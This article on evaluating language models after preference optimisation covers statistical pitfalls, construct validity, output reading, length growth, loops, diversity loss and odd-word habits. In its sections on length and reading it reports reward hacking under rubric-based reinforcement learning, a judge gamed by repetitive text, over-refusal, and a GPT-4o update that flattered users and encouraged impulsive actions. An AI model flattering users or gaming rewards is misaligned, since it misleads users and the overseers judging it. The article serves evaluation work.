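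Each interval reflects one source of random variation and holds the other fixed. Including both sources would widen the interval for extraction to roughly −2.5 to +1.4, which is still well within the limit, so the conclusion about extraction would not change.

Training seeds mattered most on routing, where the eight models ended between 48.8% and 76.9% despite having the same starting point, data and settings. With only one seed, the measured loss could have been anywhere from 17 to 45 points.

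The final scores also don't show two faults separately. When the reward margin first reached about 3, nearly 20% of routing replies broke the format. The model invented labels in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. By the end of training, format errors had dropped to 11% of replies, but the share of replies that chose the wrong label from the five allowed had risen from 15% early in training to 26%.

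#### The strict scorer

Yuan nearly reported a collapse in accuracy that had not happened, because of a marking rule. At the checkpoint where the margin reached 3, average accuracy on the extraction task was 0.616 with strict matching, but 0.988 when the marking program allowed for different ways of writing the same section. Almost all the rejected answers had the right content, with "1" for "Item 1" or the reverse. Yuan discovered the problem in a pilot run and settled the new rule before the main run.

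Strict matching would also have changed the main result. At the end of training, about 9% of extraction answers still had the right content in a different form. If the SFT checkpoint had few such answers, strict matching would have put the task well beyond the 5-point limit. More seeds or confidence intervals would not have revealed the error, because all eight models gave such answers and the program misgraded them all in the same way.

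#### How far the results reach

This is one researcher's study of one 4-billion-parameter model, and a language model wrote both the preference pairs and the test prompts. The chosen and rejected answers were easy to tell apart, unlike many pairs that people rate. Yuan suggests that routing declined most because its output, a bare label, is least like the long answers that the pairs favoured, which is plausible, but three tasks are too few to establish it. At least half the extraction items concerned a company and section that appeared in the preference data, which may have protected that task.

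No run omitted the supervised term or used it alone. Training the model to imitate 200-word answers could by itself have made it worse at one-word replies, so the preference term may not have contributed to the drop in routing performance.

Yuan wrote the analysis plan after seeing results for two of the eight seeds, and no outside party confirmed its date. The six new seeds lead to the same three conclusions, with changes of −0.21, −3.33 and −32.50. The routing loss is too large for any of these statistical doubts to undermine it.

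### What a real difference shows

A statistically reliable gain on GSM8K means that the model would probably also do better on other problems from the same hypothetical pool. Calling it a gain in mathematical reasoning also requires an argument about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences up to 2024, with 29 expert reviewers. They divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is giving short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match. If the task represents the phenomenon poorly, or the metric measures the task poorly, the score doesn't support a claim about the model's ability. AIME problems, for example, use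 numbers that people can handle without a calculator, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle large, awkward ones. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 21.1% required a structured format such as JSON, so they test the model's ability to produce that format as well as the phenomenon.

Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because agreement between the reviewers was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect), but it is very unlikely that most of the papers used such estimates or tests.

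Comparing tests with each other provides one kind of evidence. If MATH and the much harder FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* uses this example to explain convergent validity. Discriminant validity requires that tests of different abilities agree less.

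*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) grouped 56 benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure and compared how they ranked 53 models. Rankings on reasoning tests agreed with rankings on knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with rankings on other reasoning tests. The team also tried to predict hidden answers on pairs of benchmarks, first from a single ability score per model and then from a separate score for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved prediction by 0.011 for a reasoning test and a knowledge test, and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests. The tests therefore don't distinguish reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities.

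Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, having the same answer format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as being labelled as measuring the same concept. Tests marked by a judge model formed a separate group. If a tuned model improves on three judge-marked tests with different names, that may be one finding rather than three.

Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with reasoning scores than with other bias scores. One BBQ question says that John and Maria went to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model can get this wrong through prejudice or careless reading. In a report by the technology site TecnoAndroid, Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, points out that a biased model will still pass if it recognises the trick.

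Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, but tests of the two behaviours measured distinguishable things. If a model's refusal score rises after preference optimisation, evaluators should therefore also test whether it refuses too many harmless requests.

This work doesn't justify relying on one capability test. Its 53 models range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models beat small ones at nearly everything, which makes all capability tests agree. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove this general factor. Two checkpoints of one model have the same size and pre-training, so the factor mostly drops out when they are compared, and the remaining differences can be very specific to certain abilities. DPO raised the Olmo 3 Think model's AIME score but lowered its IFEval score, and Yuan's models kept their extraction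 ability but lost a third of their routing accuracy.

Computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends using benchmarks for the more modest purpose of ranking models. According to his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the order of the models does surprisingly often. His main example is ImageNet, the image collection that started the deep-learning boom. Researchers built a deliberately different collection, ImageNot, from noisy web data, trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and found that they ranked in the same order. Hardt is also critical of benchmarks, calling them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

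On this view, "the tuned model is better than its SFT checkpoint at grade-school math" is a safer claim than "it is 3 points better". But when the models are close, even their order can change on another math benchmark. After training on random pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, Lu and colleagues' models scored slightly higher on GSM8K and slightly lower on MATH.

Every model in the ImageNot comparison also trained on the data for the task it would face, an advantage that language-model tests usually lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that language models tested directly ranked in clearly different orders on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of math problems. The two rankings agreed much better after each model had received the same kind of brief preparation for the task. An SFT checkpoint and its tuned successor may also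 differ in their familiarity with the task, particularly if the preference pairs contain problems in the benchmark's style. If equal preparation removes the gap between their scores, preference optimisation had mainly made the tuned model more familiar with the kind of test.

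## Reading the generated text

Training can make a model's answers worse without lowering any of its benchmark scores. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on Mistral's models, found that adding long reasoning traces to the supervised fine-tuning data raised scores on science and math tests but also filled ordinary chat answers with internal monologue and backtracking. Evaluators therefore have to look at the text as well as the scores. They can't read every answer, but they can run simple counts on all of them and read some closely.

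### A reading procedure

1. Before training starts, fix a set of prompts and the generation settings.
2. Save the answers of the SFT checkpoint and of several checkpoints during preference optimisation.
3. Compute a few cheap measures on every answer.
4. Draw a random sample of prompts and read the old and new answers side by side, without knowing which is which.
5. When a fault turns up, write a search for it and count it in all the answers.

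Most of the prompts should resemble what users will ask. A few should try to provoke particular faults. These can include requests for a one-word reply, requests in other languages, and harmless requests that sound risky ("How do I kill a process?"). Some prompts should be open-ended, with about 16 answers generated for each. Choosing the prompts in advance stops evaluators from picking, perhaps unconsciously, those that confirm what they expect.

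For the side-by-side reading, a script hides the models' names and shuffles which answer comes first. The reader writes down any faults and which answer is better, and looks up the names only at the end. The reading is never perfectly blind, because a reader soon guesses that the chattier answers come from the tuned model. A written list of faults to look for helps, because that guess is less likely to affect a judgement about whether a date is false than one about which answer "feels better".

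### Measures for every answer

| Measure | Definition | What a jump may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Length | tokens per answer (median and 95th percentile), with reasoning counted separately | padding or more working; after a fall, missing explanations |
| Cut-off share | share of answers that reach the token limit | loops, a missing end token or too low a limit |
| Repetition | share of four-word sequences that occurred earlier in the same answer | loops |
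| Empty output | share with no text in the answer or in the reasoning | the model has learned to skip that part, or the template is wrong |
| Wrong language | share whose main language or script isn't the requested one | training data in another language |
| Refusals | share that decline the request, found by a phrase search and checked by hand | too much caution; after a fall, weaker safety training |
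| Stock openings | share that begin with the most common five words | a learned pleasantry |
| Similarity | average similarity in meaning between answers to the same prompt | less variety, or only a shared layout |

Suppose a model writes the same 12-word sentence ten times. The text has 117 four-word sequences, but only 12 are distinct, so the repetition score is 90%. A report should give the SFT checkpoint's values beside all of these, because a refusal rate of 4% could be right for one set of prompts and far too high for another.

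### Length

Much of DPO's reputation for making answers longer comes from *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), in which Park, Ermon and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on a set of dialogues and a set of summaries. The chosen answers were on average only 5% to 8% longer than the rejected ones, but the trained models' answers were about twice as long. On the dialogues, length almost doubled within the first tenth of a pass over the data. The win rate peaked then, and further training only made the answers longer and moved the model further from its starting point.

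On the models' own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward that DPO assigns (β times an answer's gain). On the stored pairs, this reward had little or no relation to length, so checking only those pairs would not have revealed the problem. Park and colleagues conclude that the model exploits the reward on kinds of text it never saw in training.

These experiments used one small model, and newer results are mixed. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that DPO shortened answers to Arena-Hard prompts from 1,254 to 921 tokens when training started from an SFT model, and from 580 to 533 when it started from a finished chat model. Win rates rose in both cases.

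The preference pairs often explain whether a model's answers get longer or shorter. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, first trained Llama 3 8B on text about a collection of stories, then used DPO to help it answer questions about them. In the multiple-choice pairs, the chosen answers averaged 61 words and the rejected ones 135. DPO cut the model's answers from 28 words to 15, usually by dropping the reasons. On a second task, about facts that change over time, the chosen answers averaged 3 words and were again shorter than the rejected ones. There, DPO shortened Qwen3 8B's average answer from 7 words to 3 but lengthened Llama 3.1 8B's from 6 to 40.

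The source of the preference labels also affects answer length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote about 200 characters more per answer than one trained on pairs labelled by model size, as expected if the judge favours long answers. Reinforcement learning can have a much larger effect. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward came from checklists of points that a good answer should contain, and average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The longer answers covered more of the points but also made more claims that could be wrong.

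### Answers that don't stop

Yamamoto and Kawahara also report a high score for bad text. Their version of DPO reverses the preference in pairs whose rejected answer was factually correct. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way reached 98.2% accuracy on the questions about changing facts, up from 88.5% before preference training. But 18% of the answers were more than 1,000 words long, although the questions need only a name. In a sample of 300 of these long answers, 95% of the sentences repeated one or two others. One answer stated 113 times that a man had played for Hungary's national football team from 1996 to 1997.

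The judge model accepted 98.8% of these overlong answers, which a user would have considered broken, because its instructions were to check whether the text contained the expected fact.

The share of responses to the story questions that hit the length limit rose from 2.8% halfway through training to 14.0% at the end. These responses usually gave the answer about 6% of the way through the text and then repeated one sentence, so a higher limit would only have produced more repeats. The likely cause is the reversed pairs, which lower the probability of the chosen responses, including the token that ends them. Leaving that token out of the loss made the loops rarer but didn't eliminate them. A fault like this may not affect the median length, because most responses are still normal, but it will show up in the cut-off share and the repetition score.

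### Loss of variety

Scores for single answers cannot detect a loss of variety, because the answers that remain are good. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning. For example, if a user asks for a bakery name 16 times and gets the same excellent name each time, each answer deserves full marks, but the user gets only one idea.

The usual measure turns each of $K$ answers to a prompt into a vector $e_i$ with an embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together, and averages the similarity over all pairs:

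$$
S = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)
$$

Variety is then $1-S$, which is 0 when all the answers mean the same.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a loss. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues that RLHF and DPO greatly overrepresent majority taste. The argument follows from the formula for the best possible model behind DPO. If a share $p$ of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward difference of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so

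$$
\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}
$$

Suppose the SFT checkpoint writes A and B equally often and 60% of raters prefer A. With β = 0.1, the ideal model's ratio of A to B is $1.5^{10}$, about 58, so it writes A 98% of the time. Real runs stop well short of this, so the formula is a better guide to which output becomes more common than to how much more common it becomes.

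In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models lost at each stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows the changes in percentage points, taking the pre-trained model's variety as 100%.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
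| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO reduced the Think model's variety only slightly because SFT had left little to remove. That can't be the whole explanation, since DPO removed over a third of the Instruct model's remaining variety but only about a tenth of the Think model's. The two models' preference pairs also differed, and the Instruct set included some that a GPT model had judged. The training stages aren't fully separate either, because the Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint.

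On some tasks, counting distinct phrases would have given the opposite result from measuring variety of meaning. On story prompts, variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the pre-trained model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge still preferred the finished model's stories in over 97% of comparisons.

Some of the drop in variety is harmless, because wrong answers differ from each other and good training removes them. To exclude this effect, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. They found that 83% of the drop remained on IFEval and 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

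#### What counts as too similar

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so comparing them with random pairs makes a score of 0.8 look more alarming than it is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues themselves call the random pairs only a reference for the scale. Some of the effect remains, however, since same-prompt pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often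 as pairs with different ideas did.

Counting ideas directly makes repetition easier to see. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The others included a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier.

Neither study compares a model before and after preference optimisation. The SFT checkpoint's answers to the same prompts are a natural baseline for that comparison, and no fixed threshold is necessary. If similarity rises, the next step is to read the answers and count the ideas, because the model could also raise it by starting to use the same headings. Similarity could also fall. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models are more varied than the text they should imitate, and fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety.

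### Odd words

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit in ChatGPT that no standard measure would have caught. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The company was already checking for verbal tics because users had complained about an overfamiliar tone, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked it to include those words in the check.

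The habit of mentioning goblins got worse with GPT-5.4, mostly in responses that used the optional "Nerdy" personality. These made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher.

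The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training the words became more common without that prompt too, by almost the same proportion. Some outputs with creatures also ended up in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well. This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures for a model trained without the reward. The explanation is still convincing, because the words were concentrated in one personality and the reward for that personality favoured them. The training was reinforcement learning, but preference pairs could teach the same habit if the chosen answers show it more often than the rejected ones.

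To find such words without knowing them in advance, an evaluator can count the answers that contain each word, $a$ of $n$ new answers and $b$ of $m$ old ones, and rank the words by

$$
\log\frac{(a+0.5)/(n+1)}{(b+0.5)/(m+1)}
$$

The added constants prevent infinite values for words that never occurred in the old answers. Counting answers rather than occurrences prevents one answer that repeats itself from dominating the list. Very rare words will still produce some large values by chance, so the evaluator should ignore words that occur in only a handful of answers.

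### How many answers to read

If a share $p$ of all answers has a particular fault, the chance that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen answers has it is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| True rate of the fault | 20 answers | 50 answers | 150 answers | 300 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2% | 33% | 64% | 95% | over 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 78% | 95% |
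| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 14% | 26% |

Glancing at 20 answers is enough to find only very common faults. Reading 150 will usually turn up a fault that affects one answer in 50. A word that appears in one answer in 1,000 is too rare to find by reading and has to be counted.

A problem that doesn't appear in a sample may still occur at a low rate. If 100 answers contain no refusals, the true refusal rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no refusals about 5% of the time. For larger samples, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers.

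These figures apply to a random sample with one answer per prompt. Faults often cluster, for example in long conversations or in one language. If 10% of the prompts are about code, a sample of 150 contains only about 15 answers to them, so it's better to draw a separate sample from each group that matters.

Finding a fault also doesn't prove that preference optimisation caused it. Suppose a reader finds three answers in the wrong language among 150 from the tuned model and none among 150 from the SFT checkpoint. If the two models were equally prone to the fault, all three would come from the same model a quarter of the time. With six against none, the chance drops to about 3%. Searching every saved answer for the fault is usually the quickest way to settle the question.

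### Sorting benchmark failures

When a benchmark score has changed, the most useful answers to read are those that only one model got right. For each wrong answer, the reader goes through the possible causes in this order:

1. **Cut-off:** the text reaches the limit before giving an answer.
2. **Format:** the right answer is there, but the marking program failed to extract it.
3. **Misreading:** the model solved a different problem, such as how many pens Maria gave away instead of how many are left.
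4. **Arithmetic:** a step in the working is wrong.
5. **Wrong label:** the final line names the wrong option, or a number that doesn't match the working.

In the earlier invented GSM8K example, 60 answers turned wrong after preference optimisation and 40 turned right. The causes might look like this (also invented):

| Cause | Turned wrong: tuned model's faults | Turned right: SFT checkpoint's faults | Net change |
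|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 27 | 2 | −25 |
| Format | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| Misreading | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Arithmetic | 14 | 20 | +6 |
| Wrong label | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | −20 |

Cut-off answers account for more than the whole drop in score, and there is no sign that the model's arithmetic got worse. The developer should look at why answers run too long, and more math training would probably be a waste. Someone who sorted only the tuned model's failures would have seen 14 arithmetic errors and might have blamed the training for them. The causes of failure can also change during a run, as they did in Yuan's routing task.

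Some correct answers also need to be read, because a model can reach the right answer by the wrong method. If a box has two rows of two eggs, a model that adds the numbers instead of multiplying them still gets 4, but the same method would give the wrong answer for three rows of four.

In a real example from Yamamoto and Kawahara, their model had to choose why a character in a story couldn't use his own bathroom. In all eight samples, it chose the correct option, that he was trying to sneak off the ship. But in the explanation they print, the door is locked and the captain keeps the key to stop the man from leaving, which hardly supports that option. They present the case as the model recalling the story, but they also note that when the model is wrong, it typically gives a coherent but false version with the same confidence.

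### The Cantonese models

*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adapted two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, to reason and answer in Cantonese. The researchers ran the same eight test prompts with the same settings after each stage of training, and the generated text often explained the benchmark scores.

After supervised fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model's average on a set of Cantonese and English exams fell from 69.5 to 49.0, and the 30-billion-parameter model's from 74.4 to 61.9. To investigate, Cheng and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 60,850 prompts. The smaller model wrote no reasoning in 64.5% of its answers. Its developers had removed the reasoning from a quarter of its training examples so that it could also answer directly, and an empty reasoning block is very easy to learn. In at least one case, the model left the block empty and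 then reasoned inside the answer.

The larger model had a different fault. On the exams, 24.9% of its responses reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, mostly in loops of "but wait" and "maybe the problem is that", often after it had already found the right answer. Another 67.5% finished within 1,000 tokens, and only 0.1% were between 4,000 and 8,000, so the average of about 4,300 tokens gives the false impression that the model reasons at moderate length.

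DPO partly reversed the damage. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers, and a judge model helped decide which answer to prefer by scoring them, partly on how complete the reasoning was. The smaller model's average rose to 59.2, recovering half of what it had lost. The larger model's average rose only to 64.2, but its share of cut-off responses halved to 12.5%.

The evidence that empty reasoning disappeared is weaker than the evidence that it existed. Before DPO, six of the smaller model's answers to the eight test prompts had an empty reasoning block, and afterwards none did. With only eight answers, that result is still compatible with a rate as high as 31%. The higher scores in every category suggest that DPO did fix the problem at least in part, but repeating the count on a few hundred of the original prompts would have shown how completely.

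DPO also made the models worse at following the instruction to answer exam questions with only the letter of an option. The share of answers that did so fell from 99% to 70% after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 10% after DPO. This happened because the rule for building pairs required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one, and nothing rewarded following the prompt. The marking program looked for a letter at the start of each answer, so the scores after DPO underestimate what the models knew. A later stage of reinforcement learning brought the larger model back to 73.2.

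Benchmarks also missed the problem that mattered most to the project. Before supervised fine-tuning, the smaller model solved a translated GSM8K problem correctly but reasoned in Simplified Chinese, which uses the same character for two words that Cantonese writers write differently. Counting characters can detect the wrong script, but distinguishing Cantonese from formal written Chinese in the same script takes a trained classifier or someone who reads Cantonese.

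### Is reading too slow and subjective?

Reading 150 pairs at two minutes each takes five hours. That is too long to spend on every checkpoint but reasonable for a model a developer might release. The more serious objection is that the judgments are subjective. Two readers can disagree about whether an answer is condescending, and one reader can change standards halfway through. Having two people mark the same 50 pairs will show which faults on the list need a clearer definition.

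The best-known example of why readers' impressions matter is a GPT-4o update from April 2025. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the usual tests generally looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

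The testers had noticed something real that the tests missed, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so the case doesn't show that such impressions are reliable, only that ignoring them is risky when no test covers the suspected fault. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its trial depended on users' approval, which flattery tends to increase. A sensible response to a vague doubt is to collect the answers that caused it, work out what they have in common, and measure that before release.

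OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on the basis of such qualitative signals, even when user trials look good.

### Letting a model do the reading

A language model can read every saved answer. An evaluator can show it unlabelled batches of old and new answers, ask how they differ, and test each suggested difference by counting how often it appears in answers the model hasn't seen. Models can also do tedious labelling. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 identify what each of their 750 metaphors compared time to. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare outputs that mentioned goblins with outputs that didn't, but only after people had noticed the word.

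A model reader can easily miss faults that its instructions don't cover, as the judge did when it accepted 113 copies of one sentence. If it sees one answer at a time, it can't detect a loss of variety. It may also share the tuned model's preferences and so not penalise padding or flattery. In less common languages, its scores are also limited by its grasp of the language, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge about their use of Gemini 3.5 Flash to score Cantonese reasoning.

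An evaluator can test a model that reads the answers by planting known faults. The evaluator adds, say, 20 answers with loops, wrong languages or false claims and counts how many the model reports. If it finds only 14, its count of real faults is probably too low. A person should also read some of the answers that the model passed as clean, because planted faults only test for problems somebody has already thought of.
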